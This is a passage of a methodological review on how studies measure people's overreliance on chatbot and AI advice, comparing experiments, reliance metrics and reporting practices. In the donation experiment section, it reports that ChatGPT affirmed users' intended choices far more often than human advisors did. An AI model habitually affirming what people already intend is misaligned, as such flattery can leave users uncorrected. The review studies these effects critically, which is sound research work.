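Estimating a hidden initial answer makes sense only if the person would have had one. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a trip may have no plan until the reply arrives. The reply may mix true and false claims, and the person may keep some, reword others and ask about the rest, and those questions shape the next reply. There may also be no single best plan to compare the result with. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement and switch rates depend on advice being simply right or wrong, and on the person accepting or rejecting it at a clear moment.

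Some researchers simplify the conversation so that the older measures apply, while others change what they measure. Three of the main experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers controlled the model's errors, so its accuracy hardly matters, but people may respond differently to newer models.

### Fixed replies with known errors

The simplest solution is to give everyone a reply written in advance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with one reply from "Theta", an invented chatbot. The researchers had prepared the replies by asking GPT-4o to explain why a given answer was correct, so they had a fluent explanation for the wrong answer as well as the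 right one. Half of the replies each person saw were wrong, half had an explanation, and half had links to three sources.

Participants saw the reply together with the question, so the researchers measured agreement:

| What the reply contained | Agreement when the reply was right | Agreement when the reply was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
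| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Much of the 78.2% agreement with wrong answers given without any support is overlap rather than overreliance. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so many participants would have given the wrong answer anyway. As in the used-car experiment, the differences between the rows are more informative because of random assignment. Explanations increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

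Some wrong explanations were self-contradictory. In one, the chatbot wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with self-contradictory replies 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for other wrong replies with explanations. But the contradictions arose by accident in replies to three of the twelve questions, and people may have found those three questions easier.

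Because the replies were fixed, participants could also write a follow-up question but got no answer. When the reply was a right answer with no support, 71% asked a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. Many users of a real chatbot would have asked for the missing explanation, so they would not have stayed long in the situation shown in the top row of the table.

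### Adding an initial answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson also used prepared replies from GPT-4o, but had people answer before and after seeing them. The 397 participants each answered two hard law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. One group saw an ordinary reply, a second saw the same reply with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw a reply that argued for an answer without stating it.

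The researchers compared how often people followed helpful advice with how often they followed unhelpful advice. On the law school questions, the reminder improved this ratio. Highlighting and unstated answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but also seemed to make them follow right advice less often, though chance could explain the second drop. Nothing improved the ratio for the jars. The reminder result is based on only about 170 disagreements per group, and Kıyak and colleagues found no effect from a similar warning in a trial with medical students.

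The law school questions had five options, so a person and the chatbot could be wrong in different ways. When a person kept a wrong answer after the chatbot suggested a different wrong one, Bo and colleagues counted this as correct self-reliance, because switching would not have helped. Only 36% of first answers were right, so many of the decisions that raised their self-reliance score were probably of this kind. Schemmer and colleagues leave such trials out of RSR, so the two versions of the measure are not comparable.

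The jars show a simple form of partial uptake. Whether advice is good depends on the person's first guess. If a jar holds 856 beans, advice of 600 helps someone who guessed 400 and misleads someone who guessed 800. Researchers must also decide how far a person has to move before it counts as reliance:

| Minimum movement toward the advice | Trials that count as reliance |
|---|---|
| More than 1% of the gap | 79.7% |
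| More than 50% of the gap | 60.7% |
| More than 99% of the gap | 32.7% |

The same answers could therefore support a claim that people relied on the chatbot in four fifths of cases or in one third.

### A hidden error in a live conversation

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people converse freely with a chatbot but controlled whether it was right. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

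In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. The model had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. It could otherwise respond freely, and participants didn't have to use it.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
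| Puzzles on which people used the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Advice followed when people used the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer without it. Accuracy across all puzzles was 45.8% in the group without a chatbot and 31.5% with wrong advice, so wrong advice lowered it by 14.3 percentage points. People used the chat on 52.8% of puzzles. If it affected only those puzzles, accuracy on them fell by 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points. On that assumption, the chatbot caused about 27 of every 80 wrong answers that people accepted, and people would have got roughly the other 53 wrong anyway.

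Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their results show that participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, but don't show how closely they scrutinized its answers. Participants overrode wrong advice more often than right advice (20% compared with 7%), so at least some were judging what they read or had already solved the puzzle.

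Two further experiments tested whether the pattern held under other conditions. In the first, a 30-second limit per puzzle made people less accurate but did not clearly change how well they told right advice from wrong. In the second, people earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

### Scoring a reply claim by claim

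A puzzle has one answer, but a travel plan or a medical summary contains many claims. Researchers can list the claims in the chatbot's reply, mark each one true or false, and check which appear in the person's final work. A group without the chatbot shows how often each claim would have appeared anyway. In this invented example, 100 people plan a day trip with a chatbot and 100 plan it without one:

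| Claim in the chatbot's reply | True or false | Plans with the chatbot that include it | Plans without the chatbot that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at nine | True | 80 | 40 |
| The museum is free on Sundays | False | 60 | 5 |
| The castle is open in winter | False | 60 | 50 |

Each false claim appears in 60 plans, but the chatbot added 55 museum errors and only 10 castle errors. The formula for concurrent advice gives estimated switch rates of 55 / 95 = 58% for the museum error and 10 / 50 = 20% for the castle error.

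If a chatbot's claim is missing from the final plan, its absence is harder to interpret, because the person may have doubted the claim or had no use for it. Researchers must also decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and whether a wrong opening time matters as much as a wrong drug dose.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, scored free text in a similar way. At Google DeepMind, they had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some had details from a survey the person had filled in, and some had no personal information. On the last day, everyone listed uses for a paper clip and could copy from 20 prepared suggestions. The researchers considered ten of these impossible, such as slicing bread, and measured overreliance as the number of impossible suggestions in a person's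 list. A second language model counted them and made errors in 2 of 1,000 test cases.

People with the personalised models accepted about as many impossible suggestions as everyone else. The differences were 0.12 and 0.17 suggestions, and given the margins of error, an increase of much more than half a suggestion is unlikely.

The number of impossible suggestions that people accepted is a less reliable guide to overreliance. One suggestion classed as impossible, using the clip as a compass needle, works if the wire is steel and magnetised. The payment rules also encouraged copying. Participants expected 10 cents for each of up to 20 plausible uses, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. Anyone who had given up on the $2 could add doubtful suggestions without losing money, so people may have copied suggestions they didn't believe.

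### When the user's questions shape the advice

In a live conversation, a chatbot may give different advice to different people, or change its answer for the same person. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Its first reply was right on 34 of the 48 tasks, wrong on 13, and gave no answer on one. People's final answers matched 33 of the 34 right replies and 9 of the 13 wrong ones.

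Those figures treat the first reply as the advice. Someone who gets a wrong answer, asks again and accepts the chatbot's corrected answer is therefore counted as having resisted wrong advice, even though they followed the chatbot throughout. When participants repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, only 3 of 47 answers changed, all from wrong to right. In two of those cases, ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time. A researcher therefore needs to score every reply the person saw, or at least report results for the first and last replies separately.

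When people ask a chatbot poor questions, they can appear to be using its advice poorly. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and a language model to consult. People with a model identified the relevant condition less often than the model did on its own, and no more often than people who used their ordinary resources. The comparison with ordinary resources shows that the chatbot brought no overall benefit, but not where the benefit was lost.

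Scoring the conversations as well as the final answers would help show where errors arise. Suppose a model names the right condition in 90 of 100 cases when it receives the full description. In conversations with patients, its last reply names the right condition in only 60, and the patients' final answers are right in 45. The drop from 90 to 60 happens during the conversation, perhaps because patients leave out symptoms, and the drop from 60 to 45 comes from how they use the replies. Overreliance can occur only in the 40 conversations that ended with wrong advice, and only for patients who would otherwise have done better.

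Trials with clinicians also need a group that works without the chatbot. Kıyak and colleagues compared medical students who saw a warning with others who did not, which measures the effect of the warning but not the harm caused by wrong advice.

### Decisions without a right answer

Some conversations concern choices that have no correct answer. In the donation experiment in Maier and colleagues' *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the choice was how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between oneself and a malaria charity. The language model was ChatGPT-5.5, and about a quarter of the 572 participants were advisors.

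| Source of advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

People rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each scale. But the donations did not differ reliably, so these ratings would have been a poor guide to the advice's influence. Still, the donation figures are too imprecise to rule out an influence. Compared with no advice, talking to ChatGPT could plausibly have lowered the average donation by £10 or raised it by £1.

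Donation decisions have no wrong answer, so this experiment can't identify overreliance by checking whether people accept a wrong output. It can measure influence only when advice changes the decision. ChatGPT affirmed what the person intended to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Someone who might have reconsidered a selfish plan, but kept it after the chatbot approved, would show no change. To detect this effect, researchers could randomly vary whether the chatbot affirms people's first preference and compare how many keep it.

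The experiment also shows why researchers should record the advice people actually receive. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself 20 times, it gave the entire £97 to charity every time. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' suggestions.

### What Ibrahim and colleagues propose

Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to measure how much of a chatbot's reply people use and how this changes over time. They also want researchers to judge reliance by its outcome for the user, and to add measures such as confidence and clicks on sources.

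For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the normalised edit distance between a user's draft and final text. This is the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer text. The same calculation can compare the chatbot's text with the user's final version, where 0 means a perfect copy. But the number of changes is a poor guide to their importance. If a chatbot writes "Take 50 mg twice daily" and a nurse corrects the dose to 5 mg, the nurse has deleted one character of 22, a distance of 0.05, and appears to have copied the advice almost completely. Another nurse who rewrites the whole sentence but keeps the wrong dose appears far more independent. They also suggest measures of similarity in meaning, but these may miss a changed digit too, so factual work still needs to be scored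 claim by claim.

Measuring reliance over time requires repeating the behavioural test. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people reported following more of the model's advice as the five days went on. But they did the paper-clip task only once, at the end, so nobody knows whether their tendency to accept impossible suggestions also grew.

Judging reliance by outcomes lets researchers study tasks that have no answer key. Under this proposal, people over-rely if they rely on the model and do not achieve the outcome they wanted. They under-rely if they fail without it and would have succeeded by relying on it. Only the definition of under-reliance takes into account what would have happened otherwise. In the first puzzle experiment, all 80 failures in every 100 uses of the wrong chatbot would therefore count as overreliance, although about 53 would probably have happened anyway. Requiring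 that the person would have succeeded alone would solve this, but researchers would then again need an initial answer or a group without the chatbot.

Confidence can rise while reliance on a chatbot falls, although Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that rising confidence may indicate rising reliance. In the experiment with Theta, when the chatbot gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%, while average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. People who rejected the answer after seeing a source may have been confident for good reason. Confidence is therefore useful only when researchers also record what the person decided and whether the decision was right.

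### Logs of accepted suggestions

Companies can observe reliance in everyday use through acceptance logs. A programming assistant, for example, can record every suggestion it displays and whether the programmer inserts it. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Two invented programmers, J and K, each see 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 contain a mistake:

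| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted, of 900 | 270 | 298 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 100 | 30 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |

J accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often, while K rejects nearly all the wrong ones. The log alone doesn't show this difference, because it doesn't record which suggestions were wrong.

An employer could have experts check a random sample of the accepted suggestions. About 10% of J's would contain mistakes, compared with under 1% of K's. But this figure also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 suggestions were wrong, J's figure would fall to 2% even though J was no more careful. The experts therefore need to check rejected suggestions too, and calculate the acceptance rate separately for right and wrong suggestions.

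People also sometimes accept a suggestion intending to revise it. A programmer may insert faulty code because correcting it is quicker than starting from scratch. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Ashktorab and colleagues that recorded whether people copied the AI's text, added to it, edited it or corrected it. Tracking each suggestion until the work is finished would show which errors remain, but it would miss influence that leaves no copied text, such as when someone rejects a suggestion and still adopts its approach.

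Logs also don't record what people would have written alone. A company could withhold suggestions on randomly chosen tasks and compare the number of errors in the finished work. If programmers make 5 errors per 100 tasks without suggestions and 8 with them, the assistant adds a net 3 errors per 100 tasks. Wrong suggestions may have caused more than 3, while correct suggestions prevented some that programmers would have made alone.

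Without such experiments, logs are most useful for finding changes to investigate. If acceptance rises from 30% to 45% after an update, the suggestions may have improved, the tasks may have become easier, or people may have stopped reading carefully. Checking a sample of suggestions from before and after the update would help distinguish these explanations.

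## Why do measures disagree about the same behaviour?

Programmers J and K accepted the same share of suggestions, but K rejected nearly all the wrong ones and J did not. Participants A and B illustrate the same problem in more detail, because most of the measures can be calculated from their 100 trials. The right-hand column shows the scores of the best policy for someone who knows that the aid is weak on short hotel reviews. That policy is to keep the initial answer on short reviews and switch to the aid's answer on longer ones.

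| Measure | Trials it uses | A | B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that are right | 100 | 75% | 81% | 86% |
| Agreement rate | 100 | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Switch rate | 34 | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| Wrong outputs that the final answer matches | 20 | 70% | 55% | 60% |
| Right outputs that the final answer contradicts | 80 | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 22 | 50% | 64% | 91% |
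| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 12 | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Right answers on disagreements | 34 | 50% | 68% | 82% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 34 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Reliance loss, in answers | 100 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss, in answers | 100 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A's final answers match 70% of the aid's errors, so A seems to rely on it too much. But A switches to the aid's answer in 50% of disagreements when 71% would be best, so A also seems to rely on it too little.

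### Denominators, standards and behaviour

The measures conflict partly because they use different denominators. Leaving out the 8 mistakes that A had already made alone would lower the 70% to 50%.

The verdicts "too much" and "too little" conflict because they are based on different standards. Even the best policy matches 60% of the aid's errors, because it also keeps the 8 shared mistakes and accepts 4 wrong outputs on longer reviews. Calling A's 70% too high implies that a good user would match few or none. Compared with the best policy, A loses 2 answers by accepting more wrong advice and 9 by rejecting more right advice, so "too little" is the more useful verdict for someone who wants to improve A's score.

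B matches fewer of the aid's errors (55%) than the best policy does and has a higher RSR (75%). A researcher who ranked people by either measure would rank B above someone who followed the best policy, even though that policy gets five more answers right.

Other disagreements arise because the measures record different behaviour. A and B follow the aid equally often, so their agreement and switch rates are the same. Their RAIR and RSR can differ because these also depend on which outputs they follow. A log of what they checked would record another behaviour.

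### Accuracy can rise for opposite reasons

Researchers often treat a rise in accuracy as a sign that people are relying on an aid more appropriately. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why it may not be. On a task with two options, a final answer is right if the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, so

accuracy = aid's accuracy × share of right advice followed + aid's error rate × share of wrong advice overridden

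A's final answer matches 69 of the 80 right outputs and contradicts 6 of the 20 wrong ones. This gives 0.8 × 69/80 + 0.2 × 6/20 = 0.75, which is A's actual score. "Followed" here means only that the final answer matches the advice, so the 69 include 58 that A already had right.

Now consider people who cannot tell right advice from wrong and follow a share x of all outputs. If the aid is right with probability q, their expected accuracy is

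xq + (1 − x)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)x

Following more advice blindly raises accuracy whenever the aid is right more than half the time. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, people who follow half its outputs at random get 50% of answers right. Those who follow three quarters get 65%, and those who follow everything get 80%. A design that only made people follow more advice could therefore look like a successful explanation.

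Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with an aid that is right 70% of the time and two invented explanations. Their figures work out as follows for 100 outputs:

| | Outputs followed | Right outputs followed, of 70 | Wrong outputs overridden, of 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50% |
| Explanation that encourages overriding | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| Explanation that encourages following | 90 | 60 | 0 | 60% |

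Both explanations raise accuracy by 10 points, but one group catches all of the aid's errors and the other catches none. This difference would matter if the aid's accuracy changed. If each group kept following right advice and overriding wrong advice at its current rates, and the aid's accuracy fell to 50%, the group that catches errors would be right 71% of the time and the other group 43%. If the aid's accuracy rose to 90%, the first group would be right 49% of the time and the other 77%.

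### When following more than the aid deserves still helps

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following a larger share of an aid's outputs than the aid gets right. A and B both over-rely by this definition, because each follows 83 outputs when only 80 are right, and so must accept at least 3 errors. The best policy in the shared data over-relies even more, because it agrees with the aid on 90 trials.

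The same conflict appears in real data. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues on static and interactive explanations. The AI was right about 67% of the time. People with static explanations followed it on 85.9% of trials and were right on 61.5%, so Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that they over-relied. But these people overrode right advice on 10.0% of trials and wrong advice on 4.1%, so always following the AI would have raised their accuracy by about 6 percentage points. They followed the AI more often than a perfect judge would have, but less often than was best given their ability to spot its errors.

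Schoeffer and colleagues calculate a quality score to separate how well people choose which AI outputs to follow from how many they follow. It places a person's accuracy between the worst possible (0) and the best possible (1) for the number of outputs they followed. Their formulas suggest that the score depends on the AI's accuracy, although they present it as independent of that accuracy and therefore comparable across studies. When people follow a larger share of outputs than the AI gets right, the expected score for choosing blindly equals the AI's error rate. That is about 0.33 in Liu's experiment and 0.43 in another that they reanalysed, where the AI was right 57% of the time. Part of the gap between the two experiments' scores (0.29 and 0.53) therefore comes from the AIs' different error rates.

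On the shared data, A's quality score is 0.35, compared with 0.20 for blind following, even though A's sensitivity is 0. When A's initial answer differs from the aid's, A chooses between them no better than chance. But A's initial answers are better than chance and usually match the aid's when the aid is right. The quality score is calculated from every trial and ignores initial answers, so A's own skill raises the score as if it were good reliance.

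People can also beat an aid by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an aid is right on 7 of 10 trials, someone who follows 7 of its outputs at random has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the aid. More trials do not always remove the problem. Over 100 trials with an aid that is right 60% of the time, someone who follows 95% of its outputs at random has about a 31% chance of beating it. B beat the aid by one answer, 81 to 80. Someone who kept 17 of the 34 contested answers at random would do this in about 1 session in 28, so B's result is probably more than luck.

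### Do questionnaires predict what people do?

Questionnaires are cheaper than experiments with planted errors, but they can measure different things under similar names. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a three-question trust scale by McGrath and colleagues predicted people's intention to rely on an AI. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two support systems for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to use a system for later decisions. People may not act on such intentions.

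*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared a questionnaire with behaviour. In the study, 208 crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, judged eight factual claims with an AI's help. They saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose to use the verdict or to "do more research". Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants used 73% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones.

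People who used the AI's prediction more often also reported more trust after the task, with a correlation of 0.425. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its figure of 0.425 is not a second confirmation. The thesis calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance", while the original paper calls it trust.

A correlation of this size means that trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. If both quantities follow bell curves, about 64% of people with above-average trust also follow the AI more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Trust is therefore useful for describing a large group but is a poor guide to how often a single person follows the AI.

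Even this modest link is uncertain, because Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups in their experiment, which saw different kinds of explanation (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Combining groups can reverse a correlation if their averages are far apart, but these were close. Average questionnaire scores were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and people in every group used between 52% and 58% of the predictions on average. Someone may have reversed a scale in one of the analyses, which would explain the signs but not why the overall correlation is so much stronger than those within the groups. Some participants wrote that they had checked the evidence because they did not trust the AI, which fits a positive link.

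Another problem is that participants answered the trust questions last, so those who had used many predictions may have reported more trust to match what they had done.

In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking them. These findings don't necessarily contradict a positive correlation between trust and reliance. Students may trust an expert more than a chatbot but use the chatbot more because it is easier to approach, and those who trust the chatbot most may still use it more than their classmates do.

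The kind of trust measured also matters. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between people's general tendency to trust and their reliance on AI. It therefore proposes to test whether trust reported after each problem, rather than only at the end, predicts switching on the next one.

Even a questionnaire that predicted the switch rate perfectly would not detect overreliance. It would give A and B the same score, because they switch equally often.

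### Conditions that shift several measures at once

Two studies that use the same measure can also disagree because their tasks or participants differ. Task difficulty is a common cause. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites several studies, including one by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), that associate harder tasks with stronger over-reliance. Some measures would show more over-reliance on harder tasks even if people treated advice the same way on easy and hard ones.

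Suppose someone switches on half of all disagreements, whether the aid is right or wrong. On an easy task, the person and the aid are each right 90% of the time. On a hard one, the person is right 60% of the time and the aid 70%. If their errors are independent, the measures come out as follows:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 91% | 77% |
| Wrong outputs that the final answer matches | 55% | 70% |
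| Switch rate | 50% | 50% |
| RAIR and RSR | 50% | 50% |

When the task is hard, the agreement rate falls, which looks like less reliance on the aid, but the share of matched errors rises, which looks like more overreliance. Both changes come from the person's initial answers. RAIR and RSR avoid this distortion, but they would still change if people really became more willing to switch when they find a task hard.

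The best response to advice depends on the user's expertise. Raees and Papangelis cite Das and Chernova (2020), among others, for the finding that people who lack expertise rely more heavily on AI as tasks become more complex, which may be sensible. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the user's. When the two disagree, the aid is right in 31% of cases if the user is an expert who is right 90% of the time, and in 73% if the user is a novice who is right 60% of the time. If neither user has any other clue, the expert should never switch to the aid's answer and the novice always should. A switch rate of 50% is then too high for the expert and too low for the novice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so their results may be a poor guide to how professionals behave.

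Averaging over all participants can hide an effect that varies with self-confidence. He and colleagues found that people who overrated their scores followed the AI less. They also tested a tutorial that showed participants the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Participants then judged their own performance more accurately. Those who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately, though the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Those who had underrated themselves did worse. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI.

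Luck could produce a similar pattern. Each batch had only six questions, so people who overrated themselves had often been unlucky on one batch and would tend to score higher on the next, and the reverse is true of people who underrated themselves. To isolate the tutorial's effect, researchers need to compare each group with similar people who had no tutorial.

Incentives affect how much effort people will put into getting a right answer. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely less when an error would have serious consequences, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they rate the sentiment of a tweet. But paying people for right answers does not eliminate overreliance, as Shaw and Nave found with their puzzles. An experiment with small payments may therefore overstate overreliance at work, but by an unknown amount.

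Crowd workers who want to finish quickly can distort the results in either direction, depending on when they see the advice. If they answer before seeing it, the easiest response is often to keep their first answer, which looks like under-reliance. Copying the advice may be easiest when it is shown from the start, and this looks like overreliance.

A few inattentive participants can shift the averages. Suppose 90 attentive participants have an average RAIR of 60% and an average RSR of 80%, and 10 others never change an answer. The overall averages become 54% and 82%. If the 10 instead accept all the advice, the averages become 64% and 72%. Warren and colleagues excluded 22 people who had failed more than one attention or memory check. Such checks remove the least attentive people, but someone can pass them and still put little effort into the task.

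Warren and colleagues also changed their task after watching people try it. At first, participants judged whether each claim was true, but they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked them instead whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The change drew attention to the AI, as intended, but it also gave participants a cautious option that took no extra work, since they did not have to do the research. Choosing "more research" is therefore weaker evidence of independence than giving an answer that differs from the AI's.

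### What should a study publish?

Raees and Papangelis found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in 7 studies, made it worse in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6. The studies measured reliance in different ways, so the tally cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures rather than the interventions. If each study published its raw counts, a reviewer could calculate the same measure for all of them.

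Three percentages already reveal a good deal. On a task with two options, the aid's accuracy, the agreement rate and the accuracy of final answers are enough to work out how often people followed right and wrong advice. For A,

right advice followed = (80 + 83 + 75 − 100) / 2 = 69

By subtraction, A followed 14 wrong outputs and overrode 11 right ones and 6 wrong ones. But only A's initial answers can show how many of those 14 mistakes A had already made alone.

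The most useful data to publish are the number of trials in each of the eight patterns of initial answer, advice and final answer, for each participant and condition. On a two-option task, these counts are enough to calculate the agreement rate, the switch rate, RAIR, RSR and sensitivity. With more options, researchers should also report whether the final answer matched the initial answer, the advice or neither. Calculating a rational benchmark also requires the results for each case, because readers have to know which clues, such as the length of a review, were available.

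Researchers should also state how many people and trials they excluded and why, and how many participants had no trials from which to calculate a score. The table lists the measure that best fits each question and the counts that would let others check it:

| Research question | Measure | Raw counts to publish |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the aid's errors reach the final decision? | Share of wrong outputs that the final answer matches | Wrong outputs shown and matched, and the same wrong answers from people without the aid |
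| How often does advice change an answer? | Switch rate, with a re-ask control | Disagreements, switches and third answers, and changes by people who answered twice without advice |
| Can people tell right advice from wrong? | RAIR and RSR together, or sensitivity | Trials in each of the eight patterns, for each participant |
| Should people follow the aid more often, or choose better when to follow it? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | The eight patterns for each case, the clues people could see and the payoff for each outcome |
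| How far do people move a number? | Weight of advice | Initial answer, advice, final answer and correct answer on every trial, including excluded ones |
| Do people trust an alarm, its silence or both? | Compliance and alarm reliance, scored separately | True alarms, false alarms, missed faults and correct silences, with the number of actions and checks in each |
| Do people check the aid? | Information sampling or source clicks | Right and wrong outputs shown, outputs checked and errors found |
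| Does the aid improve decisions? | Accuracy with the aid, compared with the person alone and the aid alone | Right answers by each of the three on the same cases |
| Does stated trust match behaviour? | Questionnaire score beside a behavioural measure | Each participant's score, when they gave it, and their trials in each of the eight patterns |
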